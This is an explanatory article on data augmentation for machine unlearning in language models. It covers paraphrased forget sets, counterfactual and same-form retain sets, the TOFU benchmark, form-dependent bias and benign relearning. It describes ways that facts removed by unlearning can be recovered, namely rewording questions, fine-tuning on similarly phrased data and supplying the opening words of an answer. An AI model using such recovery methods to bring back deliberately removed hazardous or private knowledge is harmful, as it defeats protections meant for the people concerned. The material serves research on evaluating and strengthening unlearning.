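# Data augmentation for unlearning: paraphrased forget sets and counterfactual retain sets

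## What are forget and retain sets, and what can be added to them?

Data augmentation for unlearning means adding examples to the sets used to train a language model to forget some facts and keep the rest. Machine unlearning is the wider task of removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. Reasons for doing this include privacy law (the "right to be forgotten") and copyright, and some developers also want to remove hazardous knowledge, such as help with biological weapons. Deleting the data and retraining from scratch would work, but it is far too expensive for a large model, so researchers usually fine-tune the existing model on a small amount of data instead.

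That data is divided into a *forget set*, which contains examples of the knowledge a model should lose, and a *retain set*, which contains examples that represent what it should keep. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe the textbook standard of success, which is that the unlearned model should behave like a *retrained reference model*, one trained without the forget data. They add that full retraining is generally infeasible for large language models, so the looser goal is for the model to lose its memory of the forget set and keep everything else.

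The retain set often has only a few hundred examples, but it has to represent everything the model should still know. The forget set is also a sample, since one fact can be worded in many ways. Unlearning can therefore fail in two ways. In *under-forgetting*, the model still reveals the target fact when a prompt is worded differently or reaches the fact indirectly. In *over-forgetting*, the training damages knowledge outside the target. Additions to either set are meant to make it more representative.

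### The objective and the standard methods

Most fine-tuning methods fit one formula, which Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, write as

$$\min_{\theta}\; -\mathcal{L}_f(\theta) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_r(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\mathcal{L}_f$ is the prediction loss on the forget set, $\mathcal{L}_r$ is the loss on the retain set, and $\beta$ sets how much retention counts. Minimising the whole expression raises the first loss and keeps the second low. For a question $q$ with answer $a$, the usual loss is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words):

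$$\ell(q,a;\theta) = -\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a|}\log p_\theta(a_i \mid q, a_{<i}).$$

Two details of this loss matter for augmentation. It is computed only on the answer, with the question as context, and it weights every answer token equally. A token in a stock phrase like "the full name of the author is" therefore counts as much as a token in the name itself.

*Gradient ascent* drops the retain term and increases the loss on the forget set, but that loss has no upper bound. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show in *Negative Preference Optimization* that, on a toy classifier, the gradient stays the same size even after the right answer has become improbable. They think this causes the collapse into gibberish they observe in language models.

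*GradDiff* (gradient difference) is the formula above with $\beta = 1$. It combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The common version draws one random retain example for each forget example, which keeps the amount of computation proportional to the size of the forget set.

*NPO* (negative preference optimization), the proposal of Zhang and colleagues, replaces the forget term with a bounded one:

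$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{b}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\,b}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{p_\theta(a\mid q)}{p_0(a\mid q)},$$

where $p_0$ is the model before unlearning and $b$ is a constant. Differentiating gives the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by $2r^b/(1+r^b)$. That factor equals 1 at the start and fades towards 0 as the answer becomes unlikely, so an example that the model has already lost stops pulling on the parameters.

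*RMU* (representation misdirection for unlearning) acts on the network's hidden activations rather than its output, pushing the activations that forget-set text produces towards a fixed random direction. Qiu and colleagues describe it as computing the loss at one layer and updating only that layer and the two before it.

A *KL retain term* can replace ordinary training on the retain set. It penalises the difference between the model's next-token probability distributions before and after unlearning, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This trains the model to reproduce its old predictions on retain text, including their uncertainty, rather than a given right answer.

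None of these retain terms protects much knowledge beyond its own examples. Ji and colleagues used gradient ascent with a KL term to remove facts about Isaac Newton, with Aristotle in the retain set. After five epochs (passes through the data), the model still gave Aristotle's birthplace but answered that it did not know Geoffrey Hinton's, which the retain set did not cover. After ten epochs, its answers about all three men had become repetitions of the word "Christmas".

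### TOFU and its scores

Most experiments on these methods use one benchmark, *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024). It consists of GPT-4-written biographies of 200 invented authors, with 20 question-answer pairs for each, or 4,000 in all. Experimenters fine-tune a model on the whole collection and then unlearn 1, 5 or 10 per cent of it (2, 10 or 20 authors). Because the authors do not exist, experimenters know exactly which data taught the model about them, and can build the retrained reference model with little compute by fine-tuning on the remaining authors alone. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for language-model unlearning, and papers from 2026 still report results on it.

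The running example will be its question about the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on 08/09/1956. The recorded answer is a full sentence that repeats the birthplace and date and ends with the name Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti.

TOFU has four scores that recur in this literature.

*ROUGE-L* measures how much of the reference answer reappears, in order, in the model's answer. TOFU uses the recall version, which divides the length of the longest common subsequence of words by the length of the reference answer.

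The *truth ratio* compares probabilities instead of generated text. Let $\tilde a$ be a paraphrase of the correct answer, and let $\hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_5$ be five false answers in the same sentence pattern. Then

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j} p(\hat a_j\mid q)^{1/|\hat a_j|}}{p(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

A low truth ratio means that the model still favours the true answer over false ones, even if it no longer generates it. Some later papers, including *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026), invert the ratio, so readers need to check its direction before comparing figures. The ratio is computed from paraphrases and false answers, which the augmented sets also contain. A method that trains on such text is training on something close to what the ratio measures, so gains on it deserve some suspicion unless other measures also improve.

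*Forget quality* compares the unlearned model with the retrained reference model by applying a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to their truth ratios on the forget set. The test statistic is the largest vertical gap between the cumulative distribution curves of the two sets of ratios, and the forget quality score is the test's p-value. A high p-value means the test detects no difference between the models, and a value below 0.05 conventionally means that it does.

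Because forget quality is a p-value, it depends on the number of questions, so scores are comparable within a split but hardly at all across splits. By the formula Maini and colleagues give, the gap must exceed about 0.30 to reach the 0.05 level with 40 questions (the 1 per cent split), but only about 0.10 with 400 questions (the 10 per cent split). In the runs of Ji and colleagues, a model with nothing unlearned scores 0.001 on the 1 per cent split and 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the 10 per cent split.

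*Model utility* measures how well a model keeps the knowledge it should retain. It is the harmonic mean of nine numbers: answer probability, ROUGE-L and a rescaled truth ratio, each measured on the retained invented authors, real authors and general world facts. The harmonic mean is close to zero if any of the nine is. Maini and colleagues warn that forget quality needs to be paired with model utility because a model that outputs gibberish may give true and false answers equally tiny probabilities and so have a high forget quality.

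Ji and colleagues report the following results on the 10 per cent split. ROUGE-L runs from 0 to 100, and DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the model to prefer replies like "I don't know" on the forget questions.

| Model | Forget quality | Forget ROUGE-L | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 98.6 | 0.62 |
| Retrained reference model | 1.0 | 39.8 | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 | 0 |
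| GradDiff | 0.009 | 19.6 | 0.17 |
| DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.7 | 0 |
| NPO | 0.09 | 15.2 | 0.26 |
| NPO with ordinary retain training | 0.29 | 25.7 | 0.53 |

These results come from a competitor's runs of other people's methods, and each row shows the epoch with the best forget quality, so the exact values are less reliable than the pattern.

Readers misjudge forget ROUGE-L more often than any other column. The reference model was never trained on these authors but still scores 39.8, so a score of zero does not indicate perfect forgetting. The model has learned from the other authors how such answers are phrased, and it fills in made-up details. Asked for the full name of an author born in New York City in 1936, the retrained model in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* repeats the place and date correctly but gives the name "John Kent Bradley" instead of Edward Patrick Sullivan. By that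 paper's count, only about 28 per cent of the tokens in the forget answers carry target information, and the rest is phrasing that any competent model would share.

*SAUL* (2026) prints several unlearned models' replies to the Kuwait City question, and they show the same thing. One reply is the expected sentence with the false name Jad Ambrose Al-Shamary. By a hand count, it has about 14 of the 22 reference words in order, which gives a ROUGE-L near 0.64 even though the name is entirely wrong. Another starts "The author's full name is Basma" and then keeps repeating "experience", which scores about 0.18. This garbled reply scores lower but is the worse result, because the training has destroyed not only the name but also the ability to form the sentence, which the model should keep. So a forget ROUGE-L far below the reference model's indicates damage. Refusals are more debatable. An operator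 may well prefer "I don't know" to a confident invention, but the reference model would not refuse, and refusals on exactly these questions would reveal which authors had been removed.

### Four additions to one question

Suppose the forget set starts with only the Kuwait City question. The table lists four possible additions. The Taipei and birthplace questions are TOFU items that *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses as examples. The paraphrase and the false name are made up for illustration.

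| Addition | Question | Answer | Set | What it should teach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | An author came into the world in Kuwait City on 08/09/1956. What is he called in full? | Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti | Forget | The name should go, whatever the wording |
| Same question, false answer | The original, unchanged | Faisal Nasser Al-Rashidi | Retain | The true name is the target, and the sentence around it is not |
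| Same-form question | The same opening words, followed by Taipei and a birth date in 1991 | Hsiao Yun-Hwa | Retain | Questions of this form still have true answers |
| Different question, same author | In which city and country was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti born? | Kuwait City, Kuwait | Forget, in TOFU | Everything about this author should go |

Adding paraphrases to the forget set makes it a *paraphrased forget set*, in which several different contexts share the same fact and lead to the same name. Ji and colleagues also reword the answer, which varies the phrasing around the name. Otherwise, unlearning would apply the same update to that phrasing in every example.

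Whether the birthplace question belongs in the forget set or the retain set depends on the request. TOFU studies what Maini and colleagues call entity-level forgetting, in which everything about a person must be removed, so the question is in the forget set from the beginning. If the request were to remove only the answer to the name question (instance-level forgetting), the birthplace question would move to the retain set and mark the boundary of the deletion. That boundary would be awkward, because the birthplace question contains the same link between a name and a city, in reverse.

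The two kinds of data added to the retain set are easy to confuse because both keep the format of a forget question but change the answer. Here, *counterfactual retain data* means a forget question paired with a false answer, which the retain loss trains the model to give. A *same-form question* follows the wording pattern of a forget question but asks about something else, and the retain loss trains the model to give its true answer.

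Split the true answer into its phrasing $t$ and the name $n$, and let the false answer have the same phrasing and a false name $n'$ of equal length. With gradient ascent on the true answer and ordinary training on the false one, the quantity to minimise is, up to a constant factor,

$$(1-\beta)\log p(t\mid q) \;+\; \log p(n\mid q,t) \;-\; \beta\log p(n'\mid q,t).$$

At $\beta = 1$ the phrasing term disappears. The forget side pushes the probability of the stock phrase down and the retain side pushes it up by the same amount in the same context, so the remaining gradient acts on the names. With NPO, the two sides cancel exactly only at the start, because the forget gradient then fades. The drawback is that the last term trains the model to assert that the author's name is Faisal Nasser Al-Rashidi. Ji and colleagues avoid this by using the false answers to train an *assistant model*, a small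 model that learns to remember the forget data. They then subtract its output scores from the main model's. The retain side of the assistant's training flattens its predictions instead of reinforcing them.

The Taipei question produces no such cancellation. Its retain term raises the probability of a similar sentence after a different question $q'$, so it protects the phrasing after $q$ only to the extent that the model treats the two questions alike. The Taipei question contrasts one context (Kuwait City and 1956) with another (Taipei and 1991). It gives the model no answer to replace Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti and teaches it nothing false. A retain set can hold both kinds of example, but an experiment that adds them together cannot show which contrast caused the effect.

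## Why does a forgotten fact come back when the question is reworded?

The forget loss depends only on the probability of a recorded answer $a$ after a recorded question $q$, not on the fact they express. Training on the Kuwait City question lowers $p(a\mid q)$. The effect on the same answer after a different question, $p(a\mid q')$, or on a differently worded answer, $p(a'\mid q)$, depends on how far the change in the shared parameters spreads.

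Unlearning can suppress one wording of an answer without removing the fact. The loss is an average over the answer's tokens, so training can raise it by making any of them improbable, including the first. For example, the model may become unlikely to start its answer with "The full name of the author" but still complete "He is called" with the right name, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti.

### The first comparison across formats

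Joshi, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Evaluation of Unlearning in LLMs via Data Transformations*, ran an early test of this on TOFU. They fine-tuned two models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on the plain questions and answers, and unlearned the 5 per cent split (200 questions) in the same format. Then they tested the same facts in five other formats:

- Multiple choice adds three false options to the question.
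- The cloze test supplies the question and the answer sentence up to the fact, and measures the probability of the missing words.
- Analogy shows how some authors pair with their attributes and asks for another author's attribute.
- Odd-one-out mixes statements about forgotten and retained authors and asks which one does not belong.
- Comprehension puts the author's whole biography in the prompt, so a healthy model can simply read off the answer.

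The table shows results for Llama-2-7B after 24 steps of GradDiff. It gives ROUGE scores for plain questions and comprehension, length-normalised probability for cloze, and the share of correct choices for the rest.

| Format | Before TOFU | After learning TOFU | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, forget set | 0.403 | 0.926 | 0.402 |
| Plain question, retain set | 0.397 | 0.938 | 0.423 |
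| Cloze, forget set | 0.0032 | 0.0181 | 0.0154 |
| Cloze, retain set | 0.0034 | 0.0134 | 0.0166 |
| Multiple choice, forget set | 0.590 | 0.650 | 0.595 |
| Analogy, forget set | 0.370 | 0.405 | 0.370 |
| Odd-one-out | 0.225 | 0.210 | 0.225 |
| Comprehension, forget set | 0.417 | 0.566 | 0.513 |

On plain questions, the model appears never to have been trained on the forgotten authors. On the cloze test, it has moved only 18 per cent of the way back to that untrained state. Phi-1.5 after 18 steps shows a smaller gap, at 97 per cent on plain questions and 44 per cent on cloze.

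By step 24, the model answered plain questions about the authors it was supposed to keep almost as badly as questions about those it was supposed to forget, but its cloze score on the authors it was supposed to keep had not dropped at all. So the training had mostly damaged the model's ability to answer plain questions, whoever they were about. The cloze test gets around this damage by supplying part of the answer. In one printed example, an unlearned Llama-2 was asked which universities the invented geologist Hina Ameen attended, and it started a sentence and then repeated the word "love". When it was given the first half of the true answer, it correctly added the University of Cambridge.

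The other formats provide much weaker evidence. Multiple-choice scores differ by only six points, or 12 questions, between a model that has learned the authors and one that has not. The Kuwait City item suggests why, since its options are Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti and three names with no reference to Kuwait, so anyone could guess the answer. Odd-one-out scores stay close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing throughout. Cloze is therefore the main evidence, but its standard is a little too strict. Joshi and colleagues compare with the model before any TOFU training, whereas a retrained reference model would have learned from the other authors what TOFU's books and awards sound like. Some of the cloze gap would probably remain even after perfect unlearning.

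### Form-dependent bias

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, named this problem *form-dependent bias*, meaning that the effect of unlearning depends on the form of the training samples and fails to carry over to other expressions of the same knowledge. They use the fact that Stephen King was born in 1947 to distinguish two ways unlearning can fail.

In *cross-task transfer failure*, a model trained on question-answer pairs to forget a fact no longer answers "When was Stephen King born?" but still fills in the blank in a sentence about his birth. In *unseen token generalization failure*, training has made the token "1947" improbable in sentences about King, but the model can answer a multiple-choice question with just the letter A. No training example made that letter less probable, so the model can use its knowledge of the date to choose it.

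Ye and colleagues' benchmark, ORT, targets 200 famous real people and tests the model in four formats: plain questions, fill-in-the-blank, multiple choice, and questions whose answers must be spelled out character by character, which forces the model to use different tokens for the same word. They ran gradient ascent and NPO on ordinary text about each person. They also used question-answer pairs to run DPO and rejection tuning, which trains the model to refuse. The table shows how far each method cut the probability of the correct answer on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in per cent, with the cut on retained knowledge in brackets. The last row is their own method.

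| Method | Plain question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42 (8) | 49 (21) | 20 (8) | 15 (4) |
| NPO | 47 (6) | 53 (21) | 20 (7) | 17 (5) |
| Rejection tuning | 58 (48) | 34 (29) | 6 (5) | 19 (14) |
| DPO | 49 (33) | 27 (20) | 4 (1) | 12 (6) |
| ROCR | 71 (3) | 60 (8) | 25 (3) | 29 (2) |

Rejection tuning's figure falls from 58 to 34 to 6 as the format moves away from the training data, but the numbers in brackets fall with it, so this is a less clear case of transfer failure than it first appears. The model had largely learned to refuse plain questions, with only a modest preference for refusing those about the targets, and Ye and colleagues suspect that such methods overfit to the task format. Gradient ascent and NPO, by contrast, cut the target knowledge far more than the retained knowledge on plain questions, but most of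 that advantage disappears when the answer is a letter or a string of characters.

The results on Mistral-7B-Instruct are less clear. Gradient ascent and NPO reduced multiple-choice probabilities by only about 3 per cent. NPO cut spelled-out answers by 80 per cent, but it also cut them by 72 per cent for retained knowledge, so this result does not contradict the pattern.

These percentages are not quite comparable across columns. With four options, a model with no knowledge of King would still assign about 25 per cent probability to the right letter. The Llama model started at 71 per cent, so gradient ascent's fall to 57 covers nearly a third of the possible distance, rather than the fifth shown in the table. Rejection tuning's 6 per cent would become 9. This correction reduces the unevenness across formats but does not remove it. The other formats cannot be corrected this way, because the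 targets are real people and there is no reference model retrained without them to establish the lowest possible score.

Ye and colleagues do not try to fix this by adding more formats to the training data. The possible formats are endless, they argue, but all of them activate the same concept, so unlearning should change the concept. Their method, *ROCR* (rank-one concept redirection), edits one weight matrix $W$ in an early layer and involves no training. It records the average activation $k_f$ at the last token of "Stephen King" in five sentences, along with the average hidden state $h_f$ there, and the hidden state $h_t$ for a replacement such as Donald Trump. If $v_f$ is the layer's old output for King, the edited matrix $\hat W$ should satisfy

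$$\hat W k_f \approx v_f + (h_t - h_f), \qquad \hat W K_0 \approx W K_0,$$

where $K_0$ holds activations from other text, estimated from 100,000 Wikipedia entries. The left condition turns King into Trump for all later layers, and the right one leaves everything else alone. The solution has a closed form, and an edit takes 21 seconds, compared with up to 40 minutes for DPO. Asked for King's first novel, the edited model named *The Art of the Deal*.

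ROCR has the best forgetting score in every column of the Llama table. It also does the least damage to retained knowledge in every column except multiple choice, where DPO does less damage but forgets almost nothing. ROCR's forgetting still depends on the question's format. It scores 71 per cent on plain questions and 25 per cent on multiple choice, which is about as uneven as NPO. The edit also depends on the name appearing in the prompt. The Kuwait City question gives only a place and a date and asks for the name, so there is no token where the redirection could start.

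### Rewordings within plain question-answering

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, also tested smaller changes than a change of task. They argue that a request to forget a fact covers rephrasings of it, versions that replace the subject with an alias, versions that reverse the relation, and questions one step of reasoning away. For Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace, a question one step away might ask which continent he was born on. Their benchmark, UGBench, tests for all of these, and the first version of the paper compares 13 unlearning methods on it.

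Its best-known number is a gap of up to 43.48 percentage points between an unlearned model and the reference model on rephrased Harry Potter questions. The number is correct, but it is weak evidence about the effect of rephrasing. After unlearning with NPO, the answers to the rephrased questions had a probability score of 63.06, against 19.58 for the reference model. But NPO scored 65.05 on the original questions, which it had trained on, so it had hardly removed anything. Although the gap is reported as "up to" 43.48 points, it was the smallest among the existing methods. Showing that forgetting fails to carry over to new wording would require a low score on the original questions and a high score on the rephrased ones, but NPO scored high on both.

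The loss does not constrain $p(a'\mid q)$, the probability of a reworded answer. Wang and colleagues found that unlearned models still assigned up to 17.48 per cent probability to reworded versions of answers that the training had suppressed. This figure needs to be compared with the reference model's score, which was 19.58 on Harry Potter.

Their remedy, *PERMU*, simulates adversarial samples to find the fact-related tokens in the model's output distribution, then lowers the probability of all the tokens associated with the answer together, rather than just the recorded answer. This makes a synonym less likely to gain the probability that the recorded word loses. For models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues (2026) report improvements of up to 50.40 per cent on the original forget data and up to 40.73 per cent on the implied knowledge. Both figures are maxima over many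 comparisons, so a typical gain must be smaller.

*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), which tested the removal of individual scientific claims, shows the effect more clearly. Error rates were high on the questions used in unlearning but dropped sharply on a separate set that expressed the same claims in other words. The NPO run did not show this pattern. Forgetting was strongest on true/false and assertion-reason questions and weaker on multiple choice and fill-in-the-blank. In ORT, however, gradient ascent on Llama affected fill-in-the-blank questions most. The formats seem to have no fixed order of difficulty that a developer could rely on when choosing which ones to train on.

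Form also affects how forgotten content returns under relearning: Yoon and colleagues found on Phi-1.5, as on other models, that syntactic similarity to the forgotten questions drives the recovery. And facts can survive without any rewording, through correlated information, as Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*

### Methods that do not have this problem

Some methods that work while the model is running, without retraining its weights, handle rewording well. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), a gate compares each query with clusters of forget data and, when it finds a match, steers the hidden activations away from the forgotten content. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with TOFU's 1 per cent split, the original and paraphrased questions gave identical curves on every metric. *ICCU* (2026), which uses rules in the model's context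 to make it refuse, also did well on paraphrases, as did its baseline, a separate guardrail classifier. The classifier failed on translated questions, but ICCU handled them because its gate uses a multilingual embedding model.

A gate likely handles rewordings consistently because it decides by similarity of meaning. An embedding model already places rewordings of a question close together, so the gate treats them alike. Fine-tuning on a handful of token sequences has no such component. However, a gate leaves the knowledge in the weights, and anyone who holds them can run the model without the gate. A developer who wants the fact out of the weights has to make the unlearning generalise in another way, most obviously through the data.

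### Can anyone collect all the wordings?

Wang and colleagues think paraphrasing the forget set cannot work, because nobody can collect every paraphrase of a fact. The scale of one recent attempt supports them. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to reword TOFU's 4,000 questions in 24 ways, from changing a verb ending to changing the sentence structure, plus an unchanged control. This produced 52,916 English paraphrases, or about 13 per question. Translating them all into the study's 40 chosen languages would add about 2.1 million more. Neither count includes fill-in-the-blank questions, multiple-choice letters or spelled-out answers.

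No list of paraphrases can cover every wording of a question, but that does not mean unlearning from paraphrases must fail. The training data for nearly everything a model learns is incomplete in the same way, and models still answer questions in wordings they never saw in training. There is no obvious reason why forgetting could not also generalize from a varied enough sample. Finding out whether it does requires testing with wordings that were not in the training set.

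Whether a forgotten fact seems to come back depends a lot on how strict the test is. *SAUL* uses one paraphrase per question, written under strict rules such as never copying more than three consecutive words. *Cascade* (2026) uses 11 prompts per fact, including partial clues and direct requests to reconstruct the answer. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) scores the worst case over a set of paraphrases, some of them preceded by retain-set examples that might help the model recall the fact. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) also counts a fact as forgotten only if no query reveals it. It uses 15 variants of each question, and different models write the training and test variants so that the unlearned model cannot benefit from a familiar style.

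The result of an unlearning test can depend on how many paraphrases it uses. If each paraphrase had an independent 5 per cent chance of drawing out the fact, trying fifteen would expose it 54 per cent of the time. Real paraphrases resemble one another, so the true difference between one and fifteen is smaller, but someone who asks a few more times may still easily recover a fact that passes a one-paraphrase test.

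## Does unlearning suppress the fact or the phrasing?

Further training can bring back a forgotten fact, just as rewording can. *Relearning* means fine-tuning an unlearned model on other data and checking whether the forgotten facts return. Their return is unsurprising if the new data contains them, but harder to explain in *benign relearning*, where it does not. For example, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* got an unlearned model to produce harmful output again by training it on public medical articles.

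If the new data did not supply the fact, the fact must have stayed in the weights, and something else must have kept the model from stating it. Yoon and colleagues argue that unlearning mostly damages the phrasing around a fact, and that training on similar phrasing repairs it. They test this by rewording the forget set and checking whether the facts still come back.

### Same authors or same form

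They start with Llama-2-7B-chat trained on all of TOFU and unlearn the 5 per cent split, which covers ten authors. The target questions ask for the authors' full names and include the Kuwait City question. A name counts as recovered only if the answer contains it in full. The scores are multiples of ten per cent, so there are probably about ten target questions, with each name counting for ten points.

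They then fine-tune the unlearned model on one of two sets. The same-author set contains all the other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where Al-Kuwaiti was born. The same-form set contains name questions about authors from the retain set, such as the one born in Taipei.

To measure how similar two sentences are in form, they use a normalised edit distance:

$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2) = 1-\frac{d_{\text{Lev}}(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}.$$

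Here $d_{\text{Lev}}$ is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other, and $|s|$ is a string's length. For example, "born in Seoul" and "born in Tokyo" differ by five substitutions over 13 characters, so they score 0.62. The average score against the targets, over all sentence pairs, is 0.2349 for the same-author set and 0.4513 for the same-form set. Two grammatical measures, based on part-of-speech sequences and parse trees, show the same contrast.

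Training on the same-form set restored more names than training on the same-author set under all three unlearning methods: gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. SCRUB alternates between pushing the model away from its original predictions on the forget set and holding it close to them on the retain set. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-form set restored names within a few updates, while the same-author set restored none. SCRUB suppressed the names soonest, but same-form training could restore all of them. In one run that Yoon and colleagues report in detail, the same-form set had recovered 20 per cent of the names after 11 steps and 80 per cent after 23, while the same-author set had recovered none after 47.

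When Yoon and colleagues trained a retrained reference model on each of the two sets, it never produced a target name. This result was less predictable for the same-author set, because its birthplace answer contains both "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" and "Kuwait City", but training on the link from name to city did not enable either model to go from city to name.

However, the comparison does not cleanly separate topic from form. The same-author questions came from TOFU's forget set, so unlearning had already damaged their answers, while the same-form questions came from the retain set. After 47 steps on the same-author set, the model's replies to the name questions had a sentence-embedding similarity of only 0.025 to its original answers, far lower than if it had written the usual sentence with the wrong name. The same-author set had not restored the ability to answer name questions at all,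 so its zero does not show whether the names had become easier to retrieve.

Yoon and colleagues also compared the two sets inside the unlearned model. The same-form questions produced hidden states and loss gradients much closer to those of the target questions. Gradients matter here because of what a small training step does. If $g_r$ is the gradient of the loss on the relearning data, $g_t$ the gradient on the targets and $\eta$ the learning rate, then

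$$\mathcal{L}_t(\theta-\eta g_r)\approx\mathcal{L}_t(\theta)-\eta\, g_r\cdot g_t .$$

The better the two gradients align, the more a training step on the relearning data lowers the loss on the forgotten answers. But most tokens in those answers are stock phrasing, so aligned gradients could mean that training is restoring the phrasing, the name, or both.

### Template tokens and keyword tokens

To separate the two, Yoon and colleagues divide each answer into *template tokens*, the generic phrasing, and *keyword tokens*, the information to forget. In the Kuwait City answer, everything from "The full name" to the word "is", including the birthplace and date, is template. The keyword is "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti". That makes 19 words of template and three of keyword. Their *loss ratio* is

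$$\text{loss ratio}=\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{template}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{keyword}}},$$

where each loss is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in that group. A ratio above 1 means that the template has become less probable, token for token, than the name.

The ratio rises steadily during ordinary unlearning. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the rigid wording of both questions and answers. Every name question opens in nearly the same way, most answers repeat the same few phrases, and each pattern reinforces the other. For a rough calculation of why this would matter, suppose ten answers share their phrasing but end in unrelated names. The ten updates to the phrasing point in the same direction and add up to ten times one update. If the updates to the names point in independent directions, they add up to only about $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2, times one update. Making the shared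 phrasing improbable is therefore an efficient way to raise the loss on all ten answers.

This could also explain the relearning result. Training on the Taipei question makes the opening probable again, and once the model reaches the word "is", it produces the name.

The best evidence for this account comes from a test that needs no relearning. Yoon and colleagues gave the unlearned model the question and the start of the recorded answer, up to the word "is". At every stage of unlearning they tested, the model completed the answer with the right name about 90 per cent of the time, even when it had mostly stopped producing names from the question alone. The added words reveal nothing about the name beyond what is in the question, and the names are invented, so the model could not have guessed them. The result therefore avoids the main weakness of Joshi and colleagues' cloze test, in which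 a model might have guessed some of the missing words. It also means that anyone who can write the first words of the model's reply can get most of the names without any training.

Other work supports this. *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?* reports that unlearning hurts performance most on retained questions with the same syntax as the forget questions. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* found that the word "Challenger" alone was enough to trigger damage. A model unlearned with GradDiff gave degraded, often incoherent answers to ten harmless questions that contained the word. A model trained to reply "No idea" to forget questions inserted "No" into six of its ten answers to the harmless questions, but into only two when the word was in lower case, so its reaction depended partly on capitalization.

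Refusal training is even shallower. Yoon and colleagues found that DPO and training on "I don't know" answers suppressed the names sooner than gradient ascent or NPO did, but same-form questions then restored nearly all of them within a few steps. This fits the template account, since training on refusals replaces the start of the answer but does little to erase the name.

### Rewording the forget questions

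If a shared pattern draws the training towards the phrasing, breaking up the pattern should push it towards the names. This is the idea behind *syntactic diversification*. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o write several versions of each name question with the same meaning but a different structure. One version mentions a person born in Kuwait City on that date who later became an author, and asks who it was. They threw out versions that changed or added a fact, and then versions too close to one another by the edit-distance score. The average similarity between the forget questions and the same-form relearning set fell from 0.4513 to 0.2241. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller open model, wrote paraphrases that worked nearly as well. (Other ways of making them come in the next section.)

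With the reworded set, the loss ratio settled near 1 and gradient ascent removed the names in fewer steps. After 50 steps of unlearning, same-form training recovered no names. When given the start of the answer, the model still produced 30 per cent of the names at step 25, but none at later checkpoints.

GPT-4o changed only the questions. The answers kept their stock phrasing, so the model could still have taken the easier option of suppressing that phrasing, but training no longer tended to produce that result. One possible reason is that a model trained on a single question pattern can learn a narrow rule against starting a certain kind of sentence after that kind of question. Varied questions provide no single cue for such a rule.

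A ratio of 1 is an improvement, but the target should be well below 1. A retrained reference model would write the stock phrasing easily and get the name wrong, so its template loss would be low and its keyword loss high. At a ratio of 1, unlearning has damaged the phrasing as much as the name. Rewording the questions makes the model lose the name more thoroughly but doesn't protect the sentence around it. *Learning What to Forget* tackles this more directly by weighting the forget loss toward names, dates and similar tokens and away from grammatical structure.

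There are two more reasons for caution. First, the relearning questions kept the original TOFU wording while the forget questions moved away from it, so the attack was weaker if relearning depends on similarity to the forget data. A stronger attack would train the model on name questions about other authors, written in GPT-4o's new styles. Yoon and colleagues do not report trying this, though it is less likely to work given that supplying the opening of an answer recovered nothing. Second, adding several versions of each name question may also give those questions a larger share of the training, which could speed up forgetting regardless of their syntax. Repeating the original questions the same number of times would have tested this.

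The effect on other knowledge was positive. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to faster unlearning, since fewer steps of gradient ascent do less damage. The averages below combine ROUGE, answer probability and truth ratio, and higher is better.

| Knowledge | Original forget set | Reworded forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Retained TOFU authors | 0.1607 | 0.3128 |
| Real authors | 0.4014 | 0.4852 |
| World facts | 0.6056 | 0.6104 |

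The score for retained authors nearly doubled but remained very low. Its ROUGE component rose from 0.10 to 0.41, but its probability component rose only from 0.004 to 0.06. A ROUGE score of 0.41 is about what Joshi and colleagues measured for a Llama-2-7B that had never been trained on TOFU.

TOFU's model utility score, calculated from the nine numbers Yoon and colleagues report, is about 0.03 after gradient ascent on the original forget set and 0.27 after gradient ascent on the reworded one. NPO with ordinary retain training kept about twice as much utility as the latter in Ji and colleagues' runs, which used a larger split. So paraphrasing makes gradient ascent less destructive but does not replace a retain set.

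### The dispute with BLUR

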